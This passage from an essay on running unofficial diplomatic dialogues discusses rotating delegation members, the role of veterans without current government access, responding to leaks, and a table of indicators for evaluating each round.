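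At IDAIS, by contrast, the doctoral student Chen Xin took part in the main meeting rather than a separate youth meeting. Chen signed at Oxford and came back to sign at Shanghai, though one student is very little evidence.

Alumni may also help a dialogue more by working in government than by attending its meetings. German Marshall Fund's *Young Strategists Forum Alumni Network* (2025) lists former participants in a comparable programme who now work in the US Defense Department, Japan's defence and foreign ministries, and Britain's Foreign Office. Serving officials can't join a strictly unofficial dialogue, but participants can brief them, and officials who are alumni already know what such meetings are for. A programme could therefore improve transfer to government even if it produced no regular participants. To find out whether it had, organisers would have to ask participants whether any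 of the officials they briefed were alumni.

### When only one side changes its people

One side can't build deep ties just by keeping all its own members. If each side has 12 people, and one side's members stay permanently while the other's serve staggered three-round terms, 96 of the 144 pairs at each round will have met at the previous round. But no pair will have met more than twice before, because the meetings end when either member leaves.

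The permanent side also gains an advantage in argument. Its members can say that the group settled a question at the second round, and nobody now on the other side was there to disagree. An agreed record reduces this advantage. The rotating side can also keep two or three members in place while the others change.

When delegations differ in size, as in the National Committee's dialogue, replacing a member of the larger one breaks up fewer familiar pairs than replacing a member of the smaller one. But if organisers only ever replaced members of the larger delegation, the smaller one would age, so it also has to change members, though more slowly.

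### A veteran without contacts

Some members no longer have access to their government but still hold the group together. Harold Saunders, whose best-known official work dated from the 1970s, helped revive the Dartmouth Conference in 2014. If the organisers had kept only people with current access, they would have lost him long before then.

Different people should run the meetings and brief officials. A veteran can chair and calm disputes, while someone who has recently left government does the briefing. It may help if the two go to the briefing together, because the official has a reason to trust the newer member and the veteran knows whether the other side has said the same thing before. Giving one seat in 12 to such a veteran is reasonable, but if half the delegation are there only because everyone likes them, the group has too few seats left for people with contacts in government.

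### When someone breaks a confidence

After a leak, members tend to suspect the newcomers, often wrongly. Suppose 24 people heard a remark, eight of them newcomers, and each newcomer is twice as likely to leak as each veteran. There is then a 50% chance that one of the newcomers leaked it, and about a 6% chance that a particular newcomer did. Removing the most likely suspect would usually punish an innocent person and leave the leaker in the group.

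If the organisers do know who was responsible, they need to find out whether it was deliberate. Naming a speaker in a trip report without understanding the rule is a different problem from selling a story to a newspaper. The leader of that person's own delegation is probably the best one to raise it, since an accusation from the other side can turn into a dispute between the delegations. The organisers should also tell the injured participant what they have done, or others will assume that breaking the rule has no consequences.

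Preventing problems with newcomers is easier than repairing them afterwards. Organisers can keep the most sensitive sessions for people who have attended before, and explain the rules to newcomers before they hear anything. They can also make the next invitation depend on conduct. When Pacific Forum chooses young leaders for a meeting, it considers how professionally they behaved and how well they worked with others at earlier ones. This doesn't work with guests who are invited only once, which is a reason to leave open a second invitation.

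### Signs to check after each round

Organisers can't tell from a return rate whether a group is healthy or closing to newcomers, so they need other evidence. Krasovska and Kyselova (2026) suggest a timetable for evaluation in *Guide for Evaluation of Facilitated Dialogues*. They wrote the guide for dialogues in Ukraine, many of them between authorities and local communities, and tested a draft on five of these in 2025. Evaluators look at how the meetings went and at early results up to two or three months after the last meeting, and at lasting effects from six months onwards. A continuing series has no last meeting, but its organisers could follow the same timetable after every round.

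| Sign | When to check | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| New agenda items and who proposed them | At the round | None, or all from long-standing members |
| Speaking time of recent arrivals | At the round | They attend but rarely speak |
| Anonymous answers about how freely people could talk | On the last day | Newcomers and veterans disagree sharply |
| Officials briefed, by side and by office | After two to three months | One side has briefed nobody, or only the same people as last time |
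| Ideas in use outside the group | After six months | None after several rounds |
| Who nominated the newcomers | Before the next invitations | Existing members nominated nearly all of them |
| Years since former officials left office | Before the next invitations | Nobody on a side served in the present government or the last one |

Old subjects return to the agenda even in groups that are working normally. Zhu and colleagues found that in company collaborations that reached a ninth meeting, about nine in ten of a meeting's broad subjects had come up before, from the seventh meeting on. They could trace only 46% of individual agenda items back to the previous meeting, although they probably missed some. A dialogue that discusses military AI at every meeting may therefore be making progress, though probably not if it keeps discussing the same three questions about it.

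Krasovska and Kyselova recommend that whoever runs the meetings keep a private journal, since changes in attitude are easy to forget and participants seldom allow recordings. They also use an anonymous questionnaire. With only four newcomers on each side, asking for both nationality and length of service could identify people, so it is safer to ask only whether this is someone's first or second round.

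Participants can inflate the number of officials they have briefed by counting people they only greeted at a reception. Organisers learn more by asking which office each official works in, whether the participant had briefed that official before, and whether the official asked for anything afterwards. Organisers don't need names, which participants may be unwilling to give.

The easiest sign to check that a delegation needs new members is how long ago its former officials left office, which published biographies often show. Five of the American members on the Deep Cuts roster are former officials, and their biographies list no government post after January 2017, so none had served under President Biden or in either Trump administration. On the German side, Kunz had worked in the foreign ministry's planning unit in 2021–22. An organiser comparing these dates would see that the American delegation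 needed the next new member.
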